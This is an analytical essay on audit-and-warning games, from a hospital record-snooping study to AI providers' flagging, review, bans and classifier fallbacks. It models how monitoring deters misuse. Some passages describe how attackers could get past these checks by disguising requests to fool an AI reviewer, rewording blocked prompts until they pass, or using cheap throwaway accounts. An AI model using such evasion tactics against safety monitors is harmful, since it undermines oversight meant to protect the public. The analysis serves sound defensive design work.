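Yan and colleagues prove that the best policy sends warnings only for the type of alert that the attacker will choose (Theorem 1). Suppose an optimal policy also warns on some other type. The auditor can drop those warnings without changing the total audit rate. This doesn't make that type more attractive to the attacker, because an attacker who went ahead after the warnings would have gained nothing on average. Innocent users then see fewer warnings, and the auditor loses no deterrence because the attacker wasn't going to use that type.

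By Theorem 2, with the same remaining budget and forecast, the auditor audits each type at the same rate with or without warnings. In both cases, the best policy spreads the audits so that all types are equally attractive to the attacker. If one type were less attractive, the auditor could move some of its audits to the type the attacker prefers. Warnings don't change what an attacker expects to gain at a given audit rate, so the same rates make the types equally attractive. An organisation could therefore work out its audit rates first and add warnings afterwards.

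The auditor also never does worse by having warnings available (Theorem 3), because it can set their probability to zero, as the optimal policy does when warnings would make users abandon too much work. The theorem assumes that the auditor knows the attacker's payoffs, so it doesn't rule out the earlier case of mixed attackers, in which adding warnings cut deterrence from 50% to 30%.

The table below uses the hospital's figures to show how the three results fit together. It assumes the published payoffs, the average daily number of alerts and a budget of 50 audits, and leaves out the usability cost. The last two columns show the auditor's expected result if an attack triggers a given type of alert.

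| Alert type | Alerts a day | Audit rate | Result without warnings | Result if this type gets warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same last name | 197 | 10.9% | −346 | −138 |
| Co-worker | 29 | 9.9% | −436 | −173 |
| Neighbour | 140 | 10.6% | −521 | −185 |
| Same address | 11 | 14.9% | −636 | −185 |
| Last name and neighbour | 25 | 14.0% | −804 | −213 |
| Last name and address | 15 | 9.9% | −1,293 | −297 |
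| All three | 43 | 9.7% | −1,737 | −346 |

At these audit rates, the attacker expects to gain 138 whichever type he chooses. The auditor does best if the attacker chooses "same last name", so only that type gets warnings. Each day, the auditor warns roughly 129 of the 197 employees who trigger it and audits about 21 of them. The other 29 audits go to the six types without warnings. Over the fifteen test days, Yan and colleagues' own averages for this budget were about −351 without warnings and −186 with them. The second figure is worse than the table's −138 partly because it includes the usability cost.

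The table also shows a weakness in sending warnings to only one type. The attacker is indifferent between all seven types, and the model assumes that he breaks the tie in the auditor's favour. The auditor could make him prefer "same last name" by moving a few audits from that type to the others. But a small difference in payoff will influence only an attacker who knows the odds precisely and doesn't mind whose record he opens. Someone who wants to read a neighbour's record, for example, can't choose to share that neighbour's last name.

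If the attack instead comes from an employee who shares the patient's last name and address, and so triggers all three rules, the auditor's expected result is −1,737. Adding warnings for that type would improve it to −346, with no extra audits and about 36 more warnings a day. An auditor who isn't sure where attacks will come from should probably warn on several types, even though one is enough under the theorem.

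### The hospital test

The data covered 56 consecutive working days in 2017 and about 10.75 million accesses. Yan and colleagues used 41 days of logs to make forecasts for the following day and repeated this for fifteen test days. For each alert where the policy would use warnings, they calculated the auditor's expected result if that alert were an attack.

The test compared the signaling game with two policies that never warn. One, the traditional method, sets the audit rates at the end of the day, and the other recalculates them as each alert arrives. These two gave similar results, so recalculating the rates helped little by itself, and the signaling game's gains came from the warnings.

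Yan and colleagues mainly compared the signaling policy with the policy that recalculates. To keep the comparison fair, they gave both policies the same budget at each alert, except that they reserved 1% or 5% of the signaling policy's budget for employees who make repeated requests. They also varied how much the hospital loses each time a warning makes an innocent employee give up. The table shows how much warnings reduced the auditor's expected loss.

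| Audits a day | Cost 1, reserve 1% | Cost 5, reserve 1% | Cost 10, reserve 1% | Cost 10, reserve 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 16.0% | 10.6% | 7.1% | 2.9% |
| 50 | 47.3% | 40.9% | 36.2% | 31.2% |
| 70 | 77.3% | 69.3% | 68.7% | 61.9% |

Warnings improved the auditor's average result in every setting Yan and colleagues tried. The smallest gain, with 30 audits, the highest cost and the larger reserve, averaged 11 points with a standard deviation of 25, which is hard to distinguish from zero. They attribute spreads like this mostly to the end of the day, when the expected loss is often close to zero.

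The percentages measure the hospital's expected loss from an attack, not how many attacks the warnings stopped. With 70 audits and the lowest cost, for instance, the loss fell from about 327 to about 74 in the units of the payoff table.

Warnings helped least at the smallest budget because the hospital must back them with audits. With 30 audits a day, it can audit only about 5.7% of same-last-name alerts, which is enough to support warnings on about a third of them. With 70, it can audit about 16% and warn on nearly all of them.

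The largest budget, 70 audits a day, is also just short of the 72 or so that would deter every type of attack without warnings in the model. The 77% figure therefore describes a hospital that already has almost enough auditors. The gain with 30 audits a day, between 3% and 16%, is more relevant to an organisation with a severe shortage.

An organisation in that position might do better to reduce the resources its audits use. Liu and Shen's *The Power of Initial Investigation in Audit Games* adds a quick first look that gathers clues before the main audits begin. The first look can miss an attack or turn up a clue where there was none, but under the simplified strategy analysed in the paper, the auditor does best to audit every target with a clue. In simulations with random payoffs, the first look saved considerably more audit resources than it used. The model has no warnings, and the first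 look helps by giving the auditor better information instead of changing what the attacker knows.

### What the test could not show

The test used real accesses and alerts, and the rate at which employees gave up after a warning, 18.6%, came from three months of the hospital's existing pop-ups. Yan and colleagues then calculated what a hypothetical, perfectly rational attacker would do, using payoffs estimated from discussions with experts. They didn't identify any actual snooping in the logs or show anyone a warning under the new policy. The gains of 3% to 77% are therefore what the theory predicts for a hospital with this pattern of alerts, and they depend on attackers quitting whenever the payoffs make quitting the better choice.

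Yan and colleagues checked whether the result depended on their choice of payoffs. When they raised the attacker's loss from an audit of a same-last-name alert from 500 to 3,500, the average gain from warnings rose from 68 to 195 points. When they raised the auditor's benefit from catching an attack from 25 to 175, the gain fell from 174 to 158. Both changes are in the direction expected from the formula a × (HL/G − R). Yan and colleagues conclude that warnings still help if the payoff estimates are imperfect.

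The check doesn't quite support that conclusion, because the auditor's policy in each run also uses the new payoff. It shows that warnings help across a range of payoffs when the auditor knows them. An auditor who misjudges the payoffs could do much worse. Suppose the auditor believes an attacker would lose 2,000 if audited, and so gives warned employees a one-in-six chance of an audit. If the true loss is 1,000, a warned attacker expects to gain about 167 by continuing, so the warnings deter nobody.

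The published paper lists several other limits. It assumes that alerts are independent, although one attack might lead to another and attackers' methods may change over time. It also doesn't show how well the algorithm handles many more alert types. In an earlier version, Yan and colleagues justified assuming a single attacker by saying that a hospital would rarely have two malicious employees active on the same day. A public AI service could hardly assume the same about its users.

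The model can handle several attackers if they act independently and have the same payoffs. If they collude or have different payoffs, the problem is NP-hard even without warnings, meaning that no known method solves it efficiently in general. Signals may help. In *Signaling in Bayesian Stackelberg Games*, Xu, Freeman, Tambe and colleagues found that general games with private information, which are hard to solve without signals, can be solved efficiently when the leader can send a separate signal to each type of follower. Yan and colleagues leave to future work a version of their game with several types of attacker.

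### When the same attacker keeps coming back

Yan and colleagues optimise against an attacker who knows the policy and responds optimally. In *Strategic Signaling for Utility Control in Audit Games*, Chen, Hu and Jiang (2022) consider this unrealistic because real attackers follow many different strategies. In their version, the same attacker returns many times, and the defender looks for a policy that limits his gains whatever he does. Each audit has a cost, which replaces the fixed audit budget.

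The defender uses a zero-determinant strategy, which Press and Dyson introduced in 2012 for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The defender chooses each move at random, with probabilities that depend only on the previous round's outcome. With the right probabilities, the two players' average payoffs must satisfy a linear equation, no matter how the opponent plays. In some games, this lets one player fix the other's average payoff.

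In the simpler of their two models, the defender either warns and then always audits, or does neither. In the other, an audit is possible after either signal but more likely after a warning. For the simpler model, Chen and colleagues derive the attacker's average payoff as

x/(x + y) × (r − s).

Here r is the attacker's gain from an attack and s is his loss from an audit. The defender chooses x, the probability of a warning after a round with no warning and no attack, and y, the probability of no warning after a round in which the attacker ignored one.

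Chen and colleagues simulated 50 rounds against five simple kinds of attacker, including one who always attacks, one who acts at random and one who copies the defender's last move. They used no real logs. They report that the attacker's payoff was lower under their policy than under other standard policies, except when the attacker never attacked.

With the paper's values of 10 for r and 5 for s, however, the policy can't fix the attacker's payoff. Someone who attacks in every round averages at least 5 and someone who always quits averages zero, so no policy can give both the same payoff. Yet when x equals y, the formula gives 2.5 for each. The mistake is treating x as a free choice, because the equations behind the formula require one of the defender's probabilities to exceed another by exactly 1, which is possible only if x is zero.

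These payoffs also rule out deterrence, because an attacker who is certain of an audit still comes out 5 ahead and so has no reason to heed a warning.

The approach works when the attacker loses more from an audit than he gains from the attack. The equations then have a solution that holds his long-run average payoff at zero. With the hospital payoffs for a same-last-name alert, the defender could stay silent until the user attacks, then warn him every round and audit with a probability of one in five. If he quits after a warning, the warnings continue. If he attacks anyway and is audited, he loses 2,000 and the defender goes back to silence. Someone who attacks every time is audited in one round out of six on average, which is the deterrence threshold.

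Chen and colleagues acknowledge they haven't studied an attacker who uses the same kind of strategy against the defender, or data that vary in value. They also don't know whether the method would work for a defender who only wants to maximise its own payoff. In practice, the defender would have to recognise the same person across requests and know whether the previous request was an attack, even when nobody had audited it.

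## What AI providers warn about, review and punish

The hospital in Yan and colleagues' test knew who opened each record, how many alerts came in each day and roughly what an employee stood to lose. An AI provider knows some of this about its own service, but outsiders have to rely on help pages and a few published totals. The help pages describe fairly well what providers do about flagged requests, but they give almost none of the numbers needed for the game.

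### From a flag to a ban

OpenAI first flags activity with software, including classifiers, blocklists and hash-matching (comparing uploaded files with a database of known illegal material). Trained reviewers then decide whether the flagged activity breaks the rules, needs closer human review or can be dismissed as low risk. If a violation is serious enough for a ban, OpenAI aims to revoke access immediately and may also ban the user's other accounts. It investigates a small share of cases in more depth, and notifies the police when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

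For less serious violations, OpenAI may email a warning that activity on the account seems to conflict with its rules. Sometimes it gives the user a chance to fix the problem before closing the account. It can also suspend an account temporarily. Users can appeal any of these decisions.

OpenAI sets a stricter timetable for developers who build products on its models through its API, an interface that connects their software to the model. It sorts their requests to GPT-5 by risk. An organisation that repeatedly reaches high risk levels gets an error and a warning email. If the high-risk requests continue past a stated deadline, usually seven days, the organisation loses access to the model.

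Google also combines software and human review. Under its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, Google notifies users in the product or by email once it has confirmed a violation. Repeated violations can lead to restrictions on the user's whole Google account. Under its *Additional usage policies* for developers, Google keeps prompts and answers for 55 days to monitor abuse, and authorised employees may assess flagged content. Google may first email a developer to ask about the use, and can go as far as closing the developer's access to other Google services.

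Anthropic warns users when it believes their prompts violate its usage policy, and may ban them for repeated violations. A milder measure, which Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* calls "enhanced safety filters", makes its detection models more sensitive for users who repeatedly break the rules. Anthropic lifts these filters after a period with few or no violations. OpenAI did something similar with its GPT-5.6 models. If an account sent many risky-looking requests about cybersecurity or biology, OpenAI could apply extra checks to everything the account sent, whatever the subject. In the game's terms, such measures reduce what an attacker can gain from his next request but add little to his penalty for the last one.

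### What the ban figures leave out

The table shows the figures that Anthropic has published since February 2025. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned, as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
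| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the latest period, up from 1.45 million in the previous six months. Part of the growth since 2024 might come from a broader definition. In August 2025, Anthropic described the bans as enforcement of its usage policy, and by January 2026 it had added breaches of its terms of service and its rules on supported regions. But the broader description already covered the 1.45 million bans, so it doesn't explain the latest increase.

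Readers cannot calculate the audit probability from these figures, because Anthropic's totals include neither the number of flagged requests nor the number that staff audited. Suppose one service audits all 20,000 of its flagged requests, and another audits 20,000 of its 2 million. If each bans 1,000 users, they report the same number of bans, but the audit probability is 100% at the first and 1% at the second.

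The number of bans is also a poor measure of how many audits took place, because an audit that clears the user doesn't lead to a ban, and software can ban an account without any audit. The latest total averages about 63,000 bans a day. If a person had spent five minutes on each, Anthropic would have needed around 650 reviewers working eight hours a day, seven days a week. That is possible, but it seems more likely that software made many of the decisions, particularly for accounts in unsupported regions.

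The appeals don't show how often bans are mistaken either. Only about 3.5% of the bans in the latest period led to an appeal, and the people who appeal are probably not typical of banned users. An innocent user may not bother to appeal, and an attacker who can easily open another account may not either.

OpenAI's descriptions of its reviews leave the audit probability just as unclear. Read literally, its April 2026 description means that trained staff assess every flagged account or conversation, so the probability would be 100% and no lottery would be needed. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, updated six days later, states that the company's team "may review flagged content", which is compatible with almost any rate. The April description might cover only flags that remain after some earlier automated sorting.

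### Matching the game to an AI service

Yan and colleagues' game needs six quantities. The hospital figures below are for an employee who opens the record of a patient with the same last name.

| Quantity | Hospital test | AI service |
|---|---|---|
| Audit probability, a | Calculated from the budget and the alert logs | The provider can measure it, but ban totals don't reveal it |
| Audit budget | 30, 50 or 70 a day | The provider knows it, but ban totals don't reveal it |
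| Attacker's gain, G | 400, estimated with an expert | Unknown, and different for each kind of request |
| Attacker's loss, L | 2,000, estimated with an expert | Providers publish the sanctions, but their cost depends on the user |
| Provider's harm, H | 400, estimated with an expert | Providers describe some harms as catastrophic but don't price them |
| Provider's benefit, R | 100, estimated with an expert | Unknown |

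A provider wouldn't need precise values for all of these to decide whether to use warnings. It only has to judge whether H/R is greater than G/L, which is when warnings help. This may be easy for biological weapons, where the harm from a missed attack could far exceed the benefit of catching one. Deciding how many users to warn is harder, because that depends directly on a and G/L.

The value of a may also differ between customers of the same service, because an audit needs a record and providers don't keep one for every customer. A 2025 version of a policy for Google's cloud service exempted customers with invoiced billing accounts from having their prompts logged for abuse monitoring, and let others apply to opt out. A provider that can't audit a request later has more reason to stop it when it arrives. OpenAI offers some organisations "zero data retention", and OpenAI's *Cybersecurity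 checks* describes an extra safeguard for them, under which a suspicious request may produce an error straight away.

A provider running a warning scheme would therefore have to estimate *a* separately for customers with different logging arrangements. A warning that staff may review the request would be false for a customer whose requests nobody can review.

### What a banned user loses

Someone who opens an AI account with a throwaway email address may lose only the account if banned, whereas a hospital knows its employees by name and can fire one who snoops. Banned users may also keep some of their data. Anthropic lets them log in to export it or delete the account, although it may restrict the export depending on the violation.

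Suppose the misuse is worth $1,000 to an attacker. If an audit would stop him from benefiting and cost him an account worth $20, the deterrence threshold is

1,000/(1,000 + 20) = 98%.

If he instead stood to lose a career worth $50,000, it would be

1,000/(1,000 + 50,000) = 2.0%.

So a provider that audits 5% of flagged requests could deter all such professionals without any warnings, as long as they knew the rate. Even with the best warning scheme, the same provider could deter only about 5% of the anonymous attackers, because they have so little to lose that only a near-certain audit would stop them.

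This calculation is generous to the provider, because it assumes that an audit wipes out the attacker's gain. If the audit comes after the model has answered, a ban doesn't take the answer back. Let S be the cost of the sanction. An audited attacker who keeps his gain ends up with G − S, so the threshold is the same as in Das and colleagues' fraud model:

a* = G/S.

If S is less than G, this is more than 100%. The attacker gains more than he loses even when he is certain of an audit, so neither audits nor warnings will deter him.

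| User (the gain is $1,000) | Cost of sanction | Threshold if an audit wipes out the gain | Threshold if he keeps the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous account holder | $20 | 98% | None, even at 100% |
| Owner of a long-used Google account | $2,000 | 33% | 50% |
| Professional with a career at stake | $50,000 | 2.0% | 2.0% |

The dollar amounts are invented, but the difference between the two right-hand columns matters for any service with cheap accounts. Many real cases will fall between the two. Someone who gets everything he needs from a single answer keeps the whole gain even if he is banned afterwards, while someone who needs a month of help from the model loses most of it if the provider bans him in the first week. Warnings should therefore deter long projects more than quick questions, provided that a banned user can't continue on a new account.

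For certain crimes, the consequences go well beyond the user's account. Providers report child sexual abuse material to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, and OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 such reports for the first half of 2026. Anthropic made 15,079 in the same period, about 84% of them from hash-matching. Because software can compare every upload with a database of known images, someone who uploads one faces a much higher risk of detection than an attacker with a 5% chance of being selected. Most other misuse isn't reported outside the company. OpenAI says it handles most enforcement, including bans for violence, directly with the user.

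Providers can raise L by finding out who their users are. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes how, in early 2026, the company rerouted suspicious cybersecurity requests in Codex, its coding agent, from GPT-5.3-Codex to the less capable GPT-5.2 and told users about the switch. Users could regain access to the stronger model by joining a programme that verifies their identity. A verified user has more to lose than an anonymous one, so the same audit rate should deter him more. But the users who agree to verification are probably those least likely to misuse the model.

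A provider can also impose a small penalty without an audit. Anthropic charges for some requests that its classifiers block before the Fable models answer, including those blocked over biology, and says it does this to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. The charge for one request is tiny, but someone testing thousands of wordings to find one that gets through pays it repeatedly. Innocent users also pay when a classifier makes a mistake. Anthropic limits the charge to the categories where its false-positive rates are lowest.

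### Where real notices depart from the model

In the game, a warning arrives before the answer, concerns one request and leaves the user free to continue. The closest real equivalent may be ChatGPT's notice of a possible policy violation. OpenAI typically either shows this notice or blocks the response when its tools detect problematic content, so a user who sees the notice can presumably still get an answer. But the tools also scan the model's answers, and a notice prompted by an answer comes too late to deter the request.

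To turn this into the game's warning, OpenAI would have to withhold the answer, tell the user that staff may review the request, and wait for the user to click "proceed" or "quit". It would also have to audit enough of the requests that triggered a warning for users to take the threat seriously.

Many notices come later still. Google sends one after it has confirmed a violation. Anthropic warns API customers when violations across their whole account reach certain thresholds. By the time a warning arrives, an attacker may already have many of the answers he wanted.

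A late notice can still deter the next request, because the attacker learns that the provider has noticed him. But if he had assumed that the provider might ban him at any moment, he also learns from an email giving him seven days to stop that he has more time than he thought. He can use the week to finish, or stop on the sixth day and keep his access. And when a provider usually warns before it punishes, an attacker who hasn't yet had a warning can assume that his current request carries little risk. In the game, the attacker suffers the loss L after a single audited attack, so deterring him with warnings first would require a much higher audit rate, or a provider willing to skip the warning in serious cases.

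API notices can also reach the wrong person. If a company runs a chatbot on OpenAI's API and one of its customers misuses it, OpenAI emails the company, and the customer may never find out. OpenAI encourages developers to attach a "safety identifier" to each end user so that it can block one person without cutting off everyone else. In cybersecurity cases, it may suspend an individual end user this way after human review and warnings. Developers without identifiers risk losing access for their whole organisation, so they have a strong reason to watch their own customers. They could show those customers the kind of real-time warning used in the model, but it would be accurate only if either company carried out the audits.

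Some notices appear in real time but leave the user nothing to decide. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* explains that an automated check can delay an answer. If the answer passes, the user gets it; otherwise, the product may withhold it. The user doesn't have to do anything while waiting, and OpenAI says the notice doesn't by itself mean it has found a violation. An attacker has little reason to give up at this point, since he has already sent the request and may still get what he wanted.

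Fallback notices are similar, because the provider has already switched the user to a weaker model. Users of Anthropic's Fable models can turn off automatic switching, in which case a blocked request pauses the conversation. They can then reword the request or send it to a less capable model themselves, but they still can't get the stronger model to answer the original request. An attacker can keep rewording the request until it passes, and the notice doesn't mention any risk of an audit.

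### A proposal to use security games for AI oversight

Kim and colleagues want AI developers to use the Stackelberg security game for three tasks. The one most like auditing flagged requests is checking the ratings people give a model's answers, which developers use to train the model. A malicious rater can submit misleading ratings, and the paper cites research in which corrupting 1% to 5% of the ratings noticeably changed a model's behaviour. The developer can audit a sample of the ratings before using them. Unlike a provider whose model has already answered a request, the developer can undo the attacker's gain by throwing out a bad rating.

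A second application is testing models before release. A developer with few reviewers has to divide them between subjects such as coding, where mistakes may be frequent but minor, and medicine, where they may be rarer but far more harmful. Each subject would be a target in the game, and the developer would assign reviewers at random, with a higher chance of review for the subjects where failures would do the most damage.

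The third is deciding which model should handle which task. Kim and colleagues expect failures and attacks to concentrate on tasks assigned to less capable models. With a fallback, by contrast, the provider uses a less capable model because it would help an attacker less. A weaker model can be easier to trick and still be the safer choice if the worst it can produce is much less dangerous.

None of the three involves warning users, although warnings might suit the first. After submitting a suspicious rating, a rater could see a message saying that someone may check it and offering the option to withdraw it. Raters work for pay, so they could have more to lose than an anonymous chatbot user, though perhaps not much more if they work through a crowdsourcing site.

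Kim and colleagues list obstacles that would also affect a warning scheme. Payoffs are hard to estimate, and the risks of a new model are often unknown until people use it. Human reviewers, weaker AI models and automated tests make different kinds of mistakes, and there is no common way to represent them in one game. An AI provider might have to revise its payoff estimates each time it released a stronger model, because the new model's answers might be worth much more to an attacker than the old model's.

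### Using an AI reviewer to stretch the human budget

Liu and Shen's first look is one way to deal with a small audit budget. An AI model that reads every flagged request and marks the most suspicious ones for staff would serve as this first look, though their paper doesn't discuss AI reviewers.

Let x be the probability that the auditor takes a first look at a target. The look turns up a clue with probability p if the target is under attack, and with a smaller probability, u, if it isn't. If the auditor audits every target with a clue and each of the others with probability y, an attacker's chance of an audit is

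xp + (1 − xp)y.

The auditor saves audits on the targets that nobody attacks. Without a first look, it has to audit these as often as the rest, because they look the same. If it audits only after finding a clue (so y is zero), it audits them only u/p times as often, while an attacker's chance of being audited stays the same. If a false clue is a fifth as likely as a real one, the auditor avoids 80% of those audits.

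Liu and Shen tested this on 100 simulated games. In one experiment with 50 targets, the budget for first looks was a fiftieth of the audit budget, and each look cost 10% to 50% as much as an audit. First looks clearly improved the auditor's result when they were cheap and accurate. An AI model could probably read a flagged request for much less than a tenth of what a human audit costs, so cost is unlikely to be the obstacle.

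The invented service from earlier has 10,089 flags a day, of which 90 are misuse, and staff can audit 500. Suppose an AI reviewer reads them all and marks 80% of the misuse and 10% of the innocent requests as suspicious. Staff then have about 1,072 marked requests and can audit 47% of them. An attacker's chance of an audit rises from 5% to about 37%, well above the one in six needed to deter him under the hospital payoffs. This adds no work for staff, and the provider doesn't need warnings.

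For this service, the AI reviewer only needs to be about 3.4 times as likely to mark misuse as to mark an innocent request. If it is worse than that, warnings can make up some of the difference. For example, if it marks 50% of misuse and 25% of innocent requests, an attacker's chance of an audit is 9.8%. The best warning scheme could then deter about 59% of attacks, compared with 30% without the AI reviewer.

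That scheme would warn users at random, including about 5,900 innocent people a day. If the AI reviewer can mark requests before the model answers, the provider could warn only the users who sent the marked requests. Staff could audit about one in five of those requests, enough to make a warned attacker quit. This would deter 50% of attacks and show the warning to only about 2,500 innocent users.

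These figures depend on the AI reviewer detecting what the original flag missed. Anthropic's classifiers are Claude models with special instructions or extra training, according to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). A second AI model that reads the same request may well make the same mistakes. It would have a better chance of avoiding them if it also read the rest of the conversation and the account's earlier activity. OpenAI says a single message can seem harmless when a pattern across several conversations suggests something more worrying.

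In Anthropic's search of its contractors' chats, an AI reviewer reduced the reading left for staff to only 62 transcripts. The result doesn't show how much misuse the reviewer missed, and an attacker's chance of an audit depends on that.

Liu and Shen assume that the attacker can't change how likely he is to leave a clue. But on an AI service, a skilled attacker could disguise his request. Suppose the first AI reviewer would mark the request 80% of the time, but only 5% of the time once he disguises it. If staff audit only marked requests, his chance of being audited is then 2.3%, lower than the 5% chance he would face if staff ignored the AI reviewer and audited flagged requests at random.

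The provider can limit this by reserving some audits for requests that the AI reviewer clears. If it reserves 200 of the 500, the skilled attacker's chance of an audit rises to 3.5%, while an ordinary attacker still faces a 23% chance. Staff can also use the reserved audits to find out what the AI reviewer misses.

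## The cost of warning innocent users

On the invented service, the basic warning scheme shows a warning to about 3,000 innocent users a day to stop about 27 attackers. Most of these users will presumably click "proceed", but if they behave like the staff at the Vanderbilt hospital, about 560 will abandon a legitimate request.

This loss is the usability cost in Yan and colleagues' game. For each type of alert, it is

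w × P × E × C,

where w is the share of users warned, P is the chance that an innocent user quits after a warning, E is the expected number of flagged innocent requests still to come that day, and C is the loss from each quit. For E, they use the forecast of all alerts, because real attacks are too rare to change the total much.

The formula uses 18.6% for P, the rate at which people quit when they saw the hospital's existing pop-ups. The logs don't record why they quit. A few may have been snooping and been deterred by the warning, in which case the formula counts a success as a cost. But the formula covers only people who quit immediately, so it leaves out the annoyance to everyone who proceeds and anything they decide not to ask next time.

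C is harder to estimate. Yan and colleagues know of no perfect measure of it for medical records, so they tried values of 1, 5 and 10, on a scale where a missed attack by someone with the patient's last name counts as a loss of 400.

### When warnings stop paying

Suppose the auditor warns an extra 1% of users. An attacker is then 1% more likely to see a warning and quit, which saves the auditor at most 1% of H, the harm from an unaudited attack. The extra warnings cost 1% of P × E × C. The 1% appears on both sides and cancels, so if

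P × E × C > H,

the auditor does best to warn nobody. This is Yan and colleagues' Theorem 5. The left side is the cost of warning everyone, and the rule holds whatever share of users the auditor actually planned to warn.

At the start of an average day, the hospital expects 197 same-last-name alerts. Warning all of those employees would make about 37 of them quit. If the loss of one employee's legitimate work is greater than about 10.9 (400/37), the hospital should turn these warnings off.

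The limit is actually a little lower, because warnings need to be backed by audits. An attacker who ignored a warning would face a one-in-six chance of an audit, which lowers the auditor's average loss from 400 to about 317. Making him quit therefore saves the auditor only about 317, and warnings stop being worthwhile once the auditor loses about 8.7 each time an innocent user quits.

In one of the hospital results, with 50 audits a day and a cost of 10 per quit, warnings still cut the auditor's expected loss by 36%, even though that cost is above the limit. This is probably because the auditor can move the warnings to a rarer type of alert. The table below shows the calculation, using the hospital's average figures at the start of a day with 50 audits.

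| Cost of a quit | Best type to warn on | Innocent quits a day | Auditor's expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Same last name | 24 | −162 |
| 5 | Co-worker | 3.5 | −191 |
| 10 | Same address | 1.6 | −200 |

The "same address" type, which leaves out combinations such as "last name and address", averages only 11 alerts a day, so warning on it scares off few innocent users. But the scheme then helps only if the attacker triggers that type, and the model again assumes that an attacker who is indifferent between types chooses the one that is best for the auditor. If he instead opens the record of someone with his last name, he sees no warning and the auditor's expected result is −346. The hospital test therefore probably understates how much scaring off innocent users would hurt an organisation whose attackers care what they get.

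The rule also becomes more permissive as the day goes on, because E shrinks while H stays the same. Yet an employee who sees a warning at 9 p.m. is no more likely to be an attacker than one who sees it at 9 a.m. The model treats the current alert as the attack and compares it with the number of innocent alerts remaining. For a service that runs around the clock, it makes more sense to compare the number of innocent users with the number of attackers over the same period.

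### A million flagged requests

Suppose an AI provider has a million flagged requests and only one is an attack. If innocent users quit as often as hospital staff, warning all of them would drive away 186,000. By Theorem 5, the provider should use warnings only if missing an attack is at least as bad as losing 186,000 innocent users. If each abandoned request costs a dollar, the attack has to do at least $186,000 of harm. An attack that helps someone make a biological weapon could easily do that much, but one that helps with a spam campaign probably wouldn't.

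A real service would have more than one attacker. If they act independently and have the same payoffs, each one who quits spares the provider a loss of H, so the harm per attack needed to justify the warning is divided by the number of attackers. The table gives the required harm of a missed attack, measured in the number of innocent users walking away that would be equally bad.

| Attacks among a million flags | 18.6% of innocent users quit | 5% quit | 1% quit |
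|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 186,000 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 1,860 | 500 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 18 | 5 | 1 |

The hypothetical service, with 9,999 innocent flags and 90 attackers, is close to the bottom row. For warnings to be worthwhile, a missed attack must be about as bad as 21 innocent users walking away. If the payoffs have the same proportions as the hospital's, counting the audits needed to back each warning raises all these figures by about a quarter.

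H is the average harm from the attacks that warnings would stop. Many attempts would fail even if the model answered, which lowers the average. A provider worried about rare catastrophes would have to multiply a very large harm by a very small probability, and both are hard to estimate.

A provider loses fewer innocent users for each attacker it stops if it warns only the users whose requests look most like misuse. Warning fewer people at random doesn't help, because it reduces the innocent users lost and the attackers stopped in the same proportion. In the earlier example, where an AI reviewer marks half of the misuse and a quarter of the innocent requests, the provider warns 2,500 innocent users and 45 attackers. It loses about 10 innocent users for each attacker it stops, instead of 21.

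### How often innocent users of Claude set off a flag

When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, its safeguards sent a conversation to a weaker model in less than 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic. A session can contain many requests, so the safeguards probably flagged a smaller share of individual requests.

The August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the classifier should catch, adding detailed exceptions for benign uses with advice from internal and external experts, and then retrained the classifier on new data. The classifier still generally caught harmful requests and dual-use research, so most of the earlier fallbacks were apparently avoidable and had come from questions the company was willing to let Fable 5 answer, such as how to interpret a lab result.

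Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the announcement of the next model, describes the 85% reduction more narrowly, as fewer flags on benign questions about basic biology and medicine. A professional biologist would have noticed much less change. Fable 5.1 still redirects queries about research and development in the life sciences.

For cybersecurity, the same announcement reports about 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Part of the drop comes from a policy change that lets Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities. A provider can always reduce false flags by permitting more kinds of requests, but then some attackers go unflagged too.

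False flags can also increase again when models improve. Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a wider safety margin in cybersecurity because the model was more capable, and its classifiers are more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes a similar change in biology, where questions trigger a switch to another model on the more capable Opus 5.5 but not on Opus 5.

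These figures show who gets flagged, but not how users would respond to a warning, because a fallback doesn't threaten them with review. The quitting rate P could be 1% or 40%.

AI users could also be threatened with a review without knowing why, while the hospital's employees knew which record they had opened. Anthropic's classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so they can flag a conversation over text that the user never typed and may not have seen. If the user had left the model to work on a long task, the warning would also stop the work until he came back and clicked "proceed".

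### Do people hold back when they feel watched?

The best recent evidence comes from a study that didn't involve chatbots. *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (Festic, Büchi and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 827 internet users in German-speaking Switzerland. Over six weeks, participants received 19 prompts, each with a notification and a news article on a sensitive topic. Each time, there was a 70% chance that both would mention the tracking of people's online data. For example, a participant might read about a new abortion ban or, in the version that mentioned tracking, about women deleting period-tracking apps because the data could be used against them under such a ban.

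People were less comfortable with all three activities tested after the versions about tracking. The odds that they felt comfortable searching for information on the topic, and pasted in a link as proof, fell by 13%, which would lower a 50% chance of searching to about 47%. The odds of answering a personal question, such as whether they had been vaccinated against COVID, fell by 23%. Comfort with sharing an opinion fell by 0.17 points on a five-point scale.

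These effects are small, but the articles raised participants' sense of being watched only slightly, from an average of 3.69 to 3.77 out of 5. The articles also didn't concern anything participants had just done. A warning that someone may read the question a user has just typed is much more direct, so it might put off many more people.

It is less clear whether such effects build up. Participants who happened to get more of the tracking articles over the six weeks were less comfortable searching on average, but not clearly less comfortable sharing opinions or personal information. This was a weak test, since almost everyone saw the articles about 70% of the time. If the effect fades quickly, a warning leads to one abandoned request. If it lasts, the warning might also stop the user from asking the next ten questions, which the game's usability cost doesn't include.

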